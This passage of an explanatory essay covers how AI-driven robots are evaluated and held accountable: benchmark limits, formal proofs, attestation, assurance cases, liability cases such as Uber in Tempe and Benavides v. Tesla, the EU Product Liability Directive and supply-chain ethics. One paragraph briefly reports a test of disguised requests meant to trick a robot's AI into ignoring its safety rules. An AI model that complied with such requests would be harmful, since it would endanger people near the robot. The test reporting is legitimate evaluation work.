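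Averages also conceal differences between tasks, so a robot's overall success rate doesn't show whether it can do a particular one. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general-purpose AI models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It played the right melody on a toy piano every time, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

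Each task had only ten scored attempts. A system that fails 26% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so a perfect score on the piano task does not rule out a high failure rate. The success criteria mostly covered the end result. For example, a model passed the shelf task if the box rested on the right shelf and the robot's hands were clear of it, even if an arm had swung wildly on the way.

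Small changes to a task can greatly affect how often a robot succeeds. An earlier DeepMind model, Gemini Robotics 2, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Poor images also reduce performance. In a simulated contest described in 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, all four general-purpose models scored lower when the testers added camera noise or obstructed the lens, as dust can in a warehouse.

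A success rate also measures the whole system, rather than the AI model alone. Researchers at Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained in advance.

Readers can also easily credit a result to the wrong system. Alongside Gemini Robotics 2.5, DeepMind published a test of whether disguised requests could trick a robot's AI into ignoring its safety rules. 凤凰网 points out that the reported 99.5% resistance was for a different model, Gemini 4 Argon. The test also used a fixed set of several hundred requests, while a real attacker who found one that worked could keep using it.

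### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has about 4.3 billion possible pairs of inputs, so a computer can try them all. With 64-bit numbers there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, and trying a billion a second would take 10²² years. A proof covers every pair because it is derived from the circuit's structure. In 1994, users found that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers for certain rare divisions, an expensive error that testing had missed. Intel afterwards made much more use of proofs for its arithmetic circuits.

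However, a proof applies only to a description of the chip, and the finished chip may have a manufacturing defect or a malicious circuit that the description does not contain. Checking for these is difficult because one modern processor has 114 billion transistors, and some methods of physical examination destroy the chip. Engineers who use those methods have to assume that the remaining chips are like the one they examined.

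Proofs that software is correct similarly assume that the hardware works as documented. In 2009 researchers completed a proof that seL4, an operating system kernel, behaves as specified. A Rowhammer attack, which flips bits in memory, could make seL4 misbehave without invalidating the proof, because the attack breaks the proof's assumptions about the hardware.

### Why a learned model has no full specification

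One line of mathematics can state the correct answer for every input to a multiplying circuit, but there is no such line for the warehouse robot's vision model. The instruction "report every person in view" is clear, but to prove that the model does this, an engineer must define "person" in terms of pixels, in a way that sorts every possible picture into those that contain a person and those that do not. An engineer who had such a definition could use it as the detector and would not need the model.

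The training pictures do not fill the gap, because they give the correct answer only for particular examples, and the model has to extend those answers to pictures nobody has labelled. If no example shows someone kneeling, the training data contains no correct answer for kneeling workers against which to check the model's output.

Zhu and colleagues argue more broadly that it is impossible to specify all the goals, side effects and constraints of AI systems completely, because these systems work out for themselves how to reach a goal. This argument applies well to a robot that plans its own work, but less well to a vision model that only labels pictures. For the vision model, the better argument is that a person is difficult to define.

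Engineers can still specify parts of the behaviour. They can require that the model still detect a person in a given picture after a slight change in brightness, and for some models they can prove that it will. That proof covers only versions of that picture, not a person in an unfamiliar posture. They can also prove that the controller never lets the arm move while the scanner signals that someone is nearby, because this rule refers to an electrical signal and needs no definition of a person.

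Another option is a statistical requirement, such as missing no more than one person in 10,000. By the same arithmetic as before, testers would need about 30,000 sightings without a miss. The sightings have to be independent and resemble those in the warehouse. Video frames of one worker walking past the robot would not be independent, and sightings of different people all standing upright would leave out the other postures workers take.

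### Attestation and silent errors

Test results for a warehouse robot are useful only if the robot runs the software that the testers examined. Attestation can provide evidence that it does. When the robot starts, a protected part of its chip computes a short fingerprint of the software. The operator's computer sends a random number, and the chip signs the number and the fingerprint with a secret key. The computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report.

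If the key is still secret and the protected part works, attestation shows which software was loaded, but not whether that software is any good. A vision model that fails to detect kneeling workers still has a valid fingerprint. An intruder who exploits a bug after the robot starts may also leave the fingerprint unchanged. If every robot shared the same key, as every Unitree G1 shared the same encryption keys, the signature could not show which robot sent the report.

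Silent data corruption can also make the right software on a genuine chip produce wrong results. The published measurements come from data centres. Meta attributed six of the 419 interruptions in its Llama 3 training run to silent data corruption. The run took about 21 million GPU-hours, so the rate was roughly 3 × 10⁻⁷ per GPU-hour, or about once in 400 years for a single GPU.

The true rate was probably higher, since the count includes only corruption that someone noticed. Google, which ran its Gemini models on its own accelerators, said in a 2023 report that it expected such errors to affect training every week or two. Neither company measured robots, which contain different chips and expose them to more heat and vibration.

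An average rate is also misleading if a few bad chips cause most of the errors. In 2021 Google engineers reported finding a few defective cores per several thousand machines, in ordinary processors rather than AI accelerators. Some of these cores miscalculated repeatedly. If one robot in 1,000 had such a chip, a maker that tested ten robots would have a 99% chance of missing the problem, and would sell about five faulty robots in a batch of 5,000. Testing a sample is therefore not enough. Each robot needs to run calculations with known answers and check its results, and to repeat this throughout its working life because chips wear out.

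### Assurance cases

An assurance case brings these kinds of evidence together in an argument. Its authors start with a claim about a machine in a particular use, divide it into smaller claims, and support each with evidence. For the warehouse robot, the main claim might be that the arm will not injure anyone while it unloads trailers in this building. Part of the case could look like this:

- **The scanner sees anyone who comes close.** The evidence is a set of tests in the building, including tests with people kneeling.
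- **The controller always responds to the scanner.** The evidence is a formal proof, together with attestation that the robot runs the proved software.
- **The arm stops in time.** The evidence is measured stopping distances and the contactors' failure records.
- **The staff leave the scanner uncovered.** The evidence is inspections and interviews.

Writing out the argument shows where it depends on something nobody has checked. In this example, the formal proof would not keep the worker safe if the staff had taped over the scanner.

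But an assurance case can make weak evidence look impressive. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, an assurance case about safety, completed the previous year. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger. Many of the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had been flying for 30 years, and they treated the safety case largely as paperwork.

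Some engineers now require authors to record reasons a claim might be false and to answer each one. Someone who did not build the robot and will not profit from selling it is often best placed to find those reasons.

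## Accountability for what a machine does

Engineers write an assurance case to show that an accident is unlikely. If a warehouse robot still breaks a worker's wrist, somebody has to find out who or what caused the injury, and somebody has to explain it to the worker and perhaps pay compensation. People use "accountability" for all of this, although a company can keep excellent records without being obliged to explain the injury to anyone.

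### Two meanings in one standard

The ISO/IEC trustworthiness vocabulary defines accountability differently for systems and for governance. For systems, it is the property that ensures an entity's actions "can be traced uniquely to the entity", a definition that goes back to a 1989 network security standard. In governance, it is the obligation of a person or organisation to account for its activities, accept responsibility for them and disclose the results.

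Traceability depends heavily on whether each action can be linked to a single user. If five technicians share the login "maintenance", the robot's log can record that "maintenance" switched off the scanner at 2:14 a.m., but not which technician did it. Separate logins solve this but give the technicians somewhat less privacy.

A joint EU–US glossary from 2023 repeats both meanings almost word for word. NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, quotes the joint glossary but defines AI accountability as a process of holding entities answerable for the risks and harms of their systems. NTIA classes evaluations and flows of information about a system as "accountability inputs", which courts, regulators and customers can use to decide on consequences. Separating these inputs from accountability itself is useful because it stops a company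 from presenting its log files as accountability.

Liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm or be penalised for it, is a separate concept. NTIA notes that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also distinguishes accountability from liability.

### Logs without answers and answers without logs

A failure can be traceable to one company without anyone having to explain it to the person harmed. Suppose the warehouse robot keeps a tamper-proof log of every camera frame, command and software version. After the accident, the log shows that an update from the vision model's developer made the model stop recognising kneeling people. But the developer has since gone out of business, the robot's builder accepts no responsibility for other firms' software, and the worker has no legal right to see the log.

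Suppose a small workshop sells a robot that keeps no log, and its arm swings into someone during ordinary use. Many countries have strict product liability, under which a maker must pay for harm from a defective product even if the maker was careful. A court may infer a defect because a sound robot does not do this. The court can question the workshop's engineers, who may honestly reply that they don't know which part failed, and it can still order the workshop to pay. The workshop is answerable and liable, but no one can trace the arm's movement to a cause.

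A company can pay compensation without giving an explanation. In September 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire truck in California with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that the terms are confidential and that the settlement avoided a jury trial. An explanation can also come without compensation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) publishes detailed explanations of accidents, but federal law bars people from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

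### An actor and a forum

In an influential 2007 definition, Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which may be a person or a body. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

On this account, calling a robot accountable makes little sense without saying who answers for it and to whom. If a warehouse robot injures a worker, its maker might have to answer to the warehouse operator under their contract and to a labour inspector under safety law, but not to the worker unless the worker sues.

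A forum also needs time and expertise. A labour inspector may have the right to read the robot's log but have no staff who can interpret it. So traceability and answerability are each much less useful alone, although neither implies the other.

### Finding everyone who caused a violation

Computer scientists have defined traceability more precisely for security protocols, the rules that computers follow to exchange messages safely. Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2019), in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, call a protocol accountable if it can identify every party whose deviation from the rules caused a security violation. Breaking a rule is not enough to make a party responsible, because some deviations are harmless.

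Künnemann, Garg and Backes, in *Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting*, define the causes as groups of parties. A group *S* caused a violation if it meets three conditions:

1. The violation happened, and everyone in *S* deviated from the rules.
2. If everyone outside *S* had followed the rules, the violation would still have occurred.
3. No smaller group within *S* meets the first two conditions.

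The correct verdict is the set of all such groups. A system provides accountability if its visible record always leads to that verdict, whatever the parties did.

The definition can be tried on the warehouse robot, which in this example stops if either its laser scanner or its vision model detects a person. The violation is that the arm moves while someone is within reach. Each of four companies has one rule to follow:

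- The chip maker tests every accelerator before shipping it.
- The model developer includes kneeling people in the training pictures.
- The integrator, which assembles the robot, connects the stop signal to the motors.
- The operator keeps the scanner uncovered.

Suppose the chip maker skips a test but the chip works, the developer leaves out the kneeling people, and the operator's staff tape over the scanner. The integrator follows its rule. The arm then hits a kneeling worker. To reach a verdict, an investigator considers what would have happened if only some of these deviations had occurred.

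| Deviations kept | Result | Cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker only | The scanner and the model detect the worker, and the arm stops | No |
| Developer only | The scanner detects the worker, and the arm stops | No |
| Operator only | The model detects the worker, and the arm stops | No |
| Chip maker and developer | The scanner detects the worker, and the arm stops | No |
| Chip maker and operator | The model detects the worker, and the arm stops | No |
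| Developer and operator | Nothing detects the worker, and the arm hits | Yes |
| All three | The arm hits | No, because a smaller group is enough |

The verdict is *{{developer, operator}}*, so these two caused the violation jointly. The chip maker broke its rule but did not contribute.

If the integrator had also forgotten to connect the stop signal, the verdict would be *{{integrator}, {developer, operator}}*, because the integrator's mistake alone would have been enough to cause the accident, and so would the other two mistakes together. A simpler test blames a company only if the accident would not have happened without its mistake. Under that test, all three could escape blame, because the arm would still have hit the worker if any one of them had avoided its mistake.

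The verdict does not divide the blame into percentages. It also does not depend on whether anyone intended the harm or could have foreseen it, though Künnemann, Garg and Backes point out that these questions matter for blame in law. Their definition covers only violations that show up in a single run, so it leaves out secrecy requirements such as noninterference.

The method also cannot find someone to blame when the rules themselves are inadequate. Suppose the rules allow a robot without a scanner and do not mention kneeling people. All four companies follow them, and the arm hits a kneeling worker. The accident happened without any deviation from the rules, so the correct verdict is *{∅}*, a list whose only entry is the empty group, which names nobody.

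### When the record cannot show who is to blame

Künnemann, Garg and Backes also prove that no record is always enough to identify every guilty party if the parties can communicate privately. They compare two situations that leave the same record but require different verdicts.

In the first situation, the operator's night manager decides to switch off the robot's stopping function, and the arm hits someone. The verdict is *{{operator}}*. In the second, the manager will switch it off only if a technician at the integrator sends a secret message. The technician sends it, the manager switches off the function, and the arm hits someone. Without the message there would have been no accident, so the verdict is *{{operator, integrator}}*. But the robot's log is identical in both situations because it records only the manager's command. Any method that determines the verdict from the log alone must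 therefore give the same answer in both situations, and be wrong in at least one.

A better log would help only if it recorded every private conversation between the companies. Künnemann, Garg and Backes consider that unrealistic, and few employees would want to work under such surveillance.

Some records do not even show which of two parties to blame. Suppose the developer tells the integrator by phone how far from a person the arm must stop. Later the developer claims to have said two metres, the integrator claims to have heard one, and either could be lying. A digitally signed message would settle this dispute, but not the one about the night manager, because a conspirator would not sign the secret message.

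The proposed solution is for the judge to accept the simplest explanation that fits the record. Here the judge would blame only the operator. With suitable definitions of "simplest", everyone the judge blames did break the rules, although someone who secretly encouraged them may escape blame. This seems a reasonable compromise for a court, since punishing an innocent company is usually worse than missing an accomplice.

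Künnemann, Garg and Backes present accountability as an alternative to assuming that the parties are trustworthy. The warehouse operator would not need to trust the chip maker to be honest if any harmful shortcut would be traced to the chip maker and cost it more than it saved. But someone still has to keep an honest record. The threat of punishment also may not deter a company close to bankruptcy, and it does nothing about faults that nobody could have prevented. Accountability can replace some of the trust between companies, but the worker still needs evidence that the arm will stop.

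### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires predicting its behaviour. When a machine changes its own behaviour through experience, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept this "responsibility gap".

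One reply is that people can be responsible for deciding to use an unpredictable machine. Someone who lets an untrained dog run loose near a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even though nobody could have predicted which child. Courts often reason this way. In 1963 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed a claim by a boy burned in an explosion after a paraffin lamp fell into an open manhole. The workmen who left the lamp there could have foreseen that a child might get burned, though not that there would be an explosion.

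This reply works for careless companies but is weaker for careful ones. If the robot's maker tested it thoroughly and had good reason to sell it, the decision to sell was not wrong, and there may be nobody to blame when the arm hits someone in a way that no test revealed. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether foreseeing a kind of accident is enough to make a company responsible for it. If it is, few gaps in responsibility remain, since every maker of a vision model knows that the model will sometimes miss people.

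Daniel Tigard, another philosopher, argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap, partly because holding people responsible involves more than blaming them. A worker can demand an explanation from the maker and insist that it retrain the model, even if nobody did anything wrong. That same year, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished several kinds of gap, including one in blame and another in public accountability. This distinction seems the most useful approach, because strict liability can ensure that the worker is compensated when no one is to blame, but it doesn't make anyone blameworthy.

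Matthias's argument also applies less directly to the many current products that do not learn while they work. The warehouse robot's vision model, for example, changes only when the developer releases an update, which the developer can test first. The model may still be too complicated for anyone to predict its mistakes, but the developer chose when to release it.

### The moral crumple zone

Unlike Matthias, who worried that nobody would be responsible, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in a 2019 paper that a human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. She called such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, because taking the blame protects the system and its makers.

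One of Elish's examples was Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Because of automation, they had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, yet they had to take over in an emergency.

Some experimental evidence supports Elish's concern. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2020 that when a human driver and an automated car shared control and both made mistakes, people blamed the driver more than the car.

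However, the nearest person may deserve blame, for example if a worker tapes over the robot's scanner after repeated warnings. To apply Elish's idea fairly, an investigator needs to ask whether the person had the time, information and authority to prevent the accident, and who designed the job. The investigator may find both the operator and the company responsible.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel but not watching the road. Investigators found that a television show had been streaming on Vasquez's phone.

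The car's detailed records showed that its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its history of her movement each time the classification changed. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms. An inward-facing camera recorded where Vasquez was looking.

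Several forums had equal access to the records but used them differently. The NTSB concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It also criticised Uber's assessment of risks, its supervision of drivers and its safety culture. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one and switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. A county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors did charge Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

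This is weak support for Matthias's gap. The software reacted as it did because of identifiable design choices by Uber, and any engineer could have foreseen that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Elish's account fits better, but not completely. The NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so Vasquez had more control than a scapegoat would. But people are bad at monitoring a car that nearly always drives itself, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed. Only Vasquez was convicted, though others' choices also contributed to the death.

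### Benavides v. Tesla

The outcome of another case depended on who had the records. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

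The car had compiled a "snapshot", a package of data from which Tesla can reconstruct what the car's systems detected. According to the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), the plaintiffs began asking for crash data in May 2023, and Tesla maintained that it had never received the complete snapshot. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the complete snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers from the start.

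Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, describe how a hacker called greentheonly found the key files within minutes in a copy of the car computer's contents. The car had marked its own copy of the data for deletion moments after sending the data to Tesla. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken action to delete the central copy too. Tesla's lawyer called its handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla's failure to produce the data was intentional, but ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of recovering it.

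Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* says that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. That appears to be a mistake, since an earlier Electrek article attributes those sanctions to a different judge in another Florida lawsuit.

The recovered data did not settle who was to blame. The reconstructed video showed the car detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer said the video proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn him. Both could be right, because the driver and the car may each have been able to prevent the crash.

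In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, including about $43 million from Tesla, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million. Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister, who were seeking answerability as well as money, told Thadani and Siddiqui that they had turned down a confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know what had happened.

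The crash could easily have become another example of a moral crumple zone. In a 2016 commercial, described in Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Tesla told viewers that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". In court, Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was entirely to blame. The jury rejected that argument but still found McGee partly responsible.

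Tesla's supporters think the jury went too far. The plaintiffs had argued that the car should have restricted where Autopilot worked, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked for hazards outside its lane. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three other business groups reply that these features were not standard in 2019, when McGee's car was made, and that McGee had overridden the car's driver assistance by pressing the accelerator. They warn that a company could face liability for adding one safety feature but not several others. This is a fair concern about punitive damages, but it is less convincing about Autopilot's design, because a system that steers for drivers also makes it easier for them to stop paying attention.

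Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the appeal as pending. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to overturn the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $129 million. Tesla had settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits by February, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*, so the public may learn less about those crashes.

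### The new EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, addresses several of these problems. Like the 1985 law it replaces, it imposes strict liability on manufacturers.

The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one explicitly covers software, whether sold separately or inside a machine, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The developer of the warehouse robot's vision model can therefore be liable as a manufacturer. A manufacturer also stays responsible for defects that arise after the sale from things it still controls, such as a bad update or the lack of a necessary security update. When a court decides whether a product was defective, it must consider the product's ability to learn and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety.

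The new rules on evidence matter most when the maker has the logs. If an injured person presents enough facts to make a claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The claimant normally still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

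- The maker fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

Courts must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. A claim about a learned model could well qualify. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions but may struggle to do so without logs. The directive therefore gives companies a reason to make their machines traceable, though it does not itself require logs.

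A case like *Benavides* might have gone differently under these rules. A court could have presumed that the car was defective when Tesla failed to produce the snapshot, without deciding whether the failure was deliberate. If the plaintiffs had won, Tesla might have had to pay all of their compensation rather than 33%, because another person's contribution to an accident does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. Tesla could then have tried to recover some of it from McGee. But the directive provides only for compensation, so it would not have supported the $200 million in punitive damages.

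The directive covers injuries to people, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. An injured warehouse worker could claim under it, but the operator could not claim for crushed pallets. Member states may also let manufacturers avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a companion proposal that would have made it easier to bring AI claims that depend on proving fault.

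Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In December 2025, Germany's cabinet approved a bill to do this. The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after the deadline, so someone injured in 2030 by a robot sold in November 2026 will still have to rely on the old rules. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an injured worker cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company.

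## Ethical standards for workers and the environment

Ethical standards for hardware require the companies that mine the materials for a device, or make, use or scrap it, to treat workers and the environment responsibly. They are meant to protect people such as a factory worker who falls ill while making a robot's chip. Product liability law may compensate a warehouse worker whose wrist the robot breaks, but it offers the factory worker nothing because no defect in the robot caused the illness.

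### Two meanings of "ethical"

Most writing about "ethical AI" concerns how an AI system's decisions affect people, rather than ethical standards for workers and the environment. *Ethical Considerations and Trustworthy Industrial AI Systems* (Vermesan, De Luca and colleagues) names five principles for AI in industry: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, explainability and justice. It also discusses energy, natural resources and waste, but as separate challenges.

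The two meanings overlap little. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 documents containing AI principles and found that 73 mentioned transparency but only 14 mentioned sustainability. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues, 2023) also uses the wide sense. Its examples include questionable monitoring of workers and software that chooses suppliers unfairly, but it focuses on how factories use AI rather than on how producing the hardware affects miners and factory workers.

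*Are You Worthy of My Trust?* (Dacon, 2023) puts non-discrimination and environmental sustainability under one heading, "well-being". Dacon is right that AI research often neglects the environment, but the two subjects need different evidence. Testers can show a warehouse robot's vision model thousands of pictures to find out whether it fails to detect dark-skinned workers more often than others, but they can't find out who mined the metal in the robot's motors by testing the model.

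### Identical robots with different histories

Whether a robot meets an ethical standard can depend on how its materials were mined. Suppose two identical warehouse robots have capacitors containing tantalum from different mines. At one mine, an armed group takes a share of every sack, while the other pays its workers properly and shores up its tunnels. Only the robot with tantalum from the second mine meets the standard, even though both unload boxes equally well and a laboratory that took them apart would find the same metal in the same places.

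The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3015* (2024), usually called the Forced Labour Regulation, bans products made with forced labour. According to its preamble, customs officers can't enforce the ban alone, partly because forced labour "does not leave any trace on the product". Investigators first have to establish what happened in the supply chain and tell customs which product to look for.

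Inspecting a device can reveal some environmental facts, such as whether the solder contains lead and how much electricity the accelerator draws. Geologists can also match some ores to a mine by their chemical composition, but only before a smelter mixes ore from many places. Even a successful match does not reveal how the miners were treated.

Economists call a quality like this a credence quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that buyers can check before a purchase, such as a robot's size, from those they discover through use, such as its reliability. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which are hard to judge even after use. One of their examples was an appendix operation, since a patient may never find out whether it was necessary.

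Credence qualities can put honest companies out of business. Suppose responsible sourcing adds $400 to the cost of a robot, and a warehouse operator would pay $600 extra for it. If only half the makers that claim to source responsibly do so, the claim is worth about $300 to the operator, which is less than the $400 that honest makers spend. Unless somebody can verify the claim, honest makers have to give up responsible sourcing or lose money.

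Trade lawyers have argued for decades about whether a country may treat two physically identical products differently because of how they were produced. In 1991 an international trade panel ruled against a US ban on Mexican tuna caught with nets that also killed dolphins, reasoning that rules about fishing methods had no bearing on tuna as a product. The panel's report never became binding. In a 1998 case about shrimp nets that drowned sea turtles, the World Trade Organization's (WTO's) appeal judges accepted that production methods could in principle justify a ban, but found that the United States had applied its ban unfairly. They accepted a revised version in 2001.

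The main trade treaty has always let countries ban the products of prison labour, and it has a general exception for protecting public morals. The preamble to the Forced Labour Regulation describes products made with forced labour as a matter of "public moral concern". This wording looks like preparation for using that exception if another country complains.

### Three workers

Comparing three workers' cases is the easiest way to test what falls under ethical standards. A robot's arm breaks one worker's wrist, solvents poison another worker in the factory that makes the robot's chip, and a manager uses the robot's cameras to time a third worker's breaks.

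The broken wrist is a safety issue, because a change to the robot or its surroundings, such as a better scanner, could have prevented it. It may also involve ethical standards if the operator knowingly sped up the arm to meet a target.

For someone buying the robot, the chip worker's poisoning concerns the ethical standards of the supply chain, not the safety of the robot. Although the poisoning is an injury, the hazard was in the factory, which is a different system from the robot, and no change to the robot's scanner or brakes would have helped. An engineer could therefore correctly certify the robot as safe despite the poisoning.

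The third case is harder to classify. If a stranger had broken into the cameras, it would be a security failure, but the manager is allowed to watch the footage. Writers on ethical AI would class the monitoring under privacy and autonomy. It also falls under the narrow sense of "ethical", because it concerns how a company treats its workers, so the two senses overlap. An identical robot in the warehouse next door may delete its footage within a second. A maker could prevent such monitoring by building a robot that can't store or transmit images, and an inspector could check this.

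### Metals from conflict areas

Tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold have attracted the most attention because armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo have long made money from them. The warehouse robot probably contains all four, with tin in its solder, tantalum in its capacitors, tungsten in the contacts inside its chips and gold on its connectors. In December 2024 UN investigators reported that the M23 rebels were collecting at least $800,000 a month from the production and trade of tantalum ore around the town of Rubaya.

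In 2010 the United States passed a law that made listed companies report on their use of these metals, and many buyers reacted by avoiding the region. In 2018 Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt used data from 2004 to 2015 to compare Congolese territories with more and fewer mines before and after the law. They estimated that the law increased battles by 44% and looting by 51% in territories with an average number of gold mines. Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea estimated in 2016 that the probability of infant death more than doubled in villages near the affected mines.

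Both studies assume that places with many mines and places with few would otherwise have developed similarly, which is hard to be sure of in a war. Still, they give good reason not to judge a company only by whether its metal comes from a peaceful country, because a robot maker that stops buying Congolese tantalum improves its record, but the miners may lose their income.

### Conditions in electronics factories

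Forced labour also occurs in factories. Verité, an American labour rights organisation, interviewed 501 electronics workers in Malaysia, a major centre for packaging and testing chips, for a study published in 2014. It classed 28% of them as being in forced labour. Many were migrants who had borrowed money to pay recruiters and could not leave until they had repaid it. Employers or agents often held their passports. The study is too old to show today's rate, but it shows that forced labour can occur in a modern factory with a well-known customer.

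Chip factories use many toxic chemicals. In 1995 Marc Schenker and colleagues reported that about 15% of pregnancies among women who worked in American chip fabrication ended in miscarriage, compared with about 10% among other women at the same companies. They linked the difference partly to solvents called glycol ethers.

In 2019 South Korea's occupational safety agency published a ten-year study of about 200,000 workers at six chip makers. Women at these companies were 1.19 times as likely to develop leukaemia as women in the general population, and 1.55 times as likely as other employed women. The second comparison is fairer because seriously ill people often do not have jobs, so almost any workforce looks healthier than the general population. The study could not establish which chemicals were responsible. Leukaemia is rare and can take years to appear, so a factory inspection lasting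 a few days would be very unlikely to detect the increased risk.

### The carbon footprint of an accelerator

Published figures for carbon emissions are much better. Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, estimated the greenhouse gas emissions of five of Google's TPUs, from the extraction of raw materials to disposal. They measured the electricity use of chips in Google's data centres and assumed that each chip would last six years. They included each chip's share of the host computer, the cooling and the building, but not racks or networking equipment.

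Making and disposing of the hardware, including a share of the building's emissions, produced between 386 and 1,101 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per chip. An earlier study of a language model assumed 150 kg for a GPU, a placeholder that its original source called arbitrary. Google's figures for manufacturing and transporting the TPU alone were 208 to 585 kg.

Electricity caused most of the emissions, but the amount depends heavily on how Google counts the clean power it buys. The table gives the results for the TPU v6e, released in 2024. Manufacturing, construction and disposal add 692 kg in every row.

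| How to count the electricity | Grams of CO₂e per kWh | Electricity over six years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the local grids | 366 | 5,759 kg | 6,451 kg |
| With credit for clean power matched hour by hour on the same grid | 212 | 3,305 kg | 3,997 kg |
| With credit for clean power bought at any time of year across a wide region | 135 | 2,141 kg | 2,833 kg |

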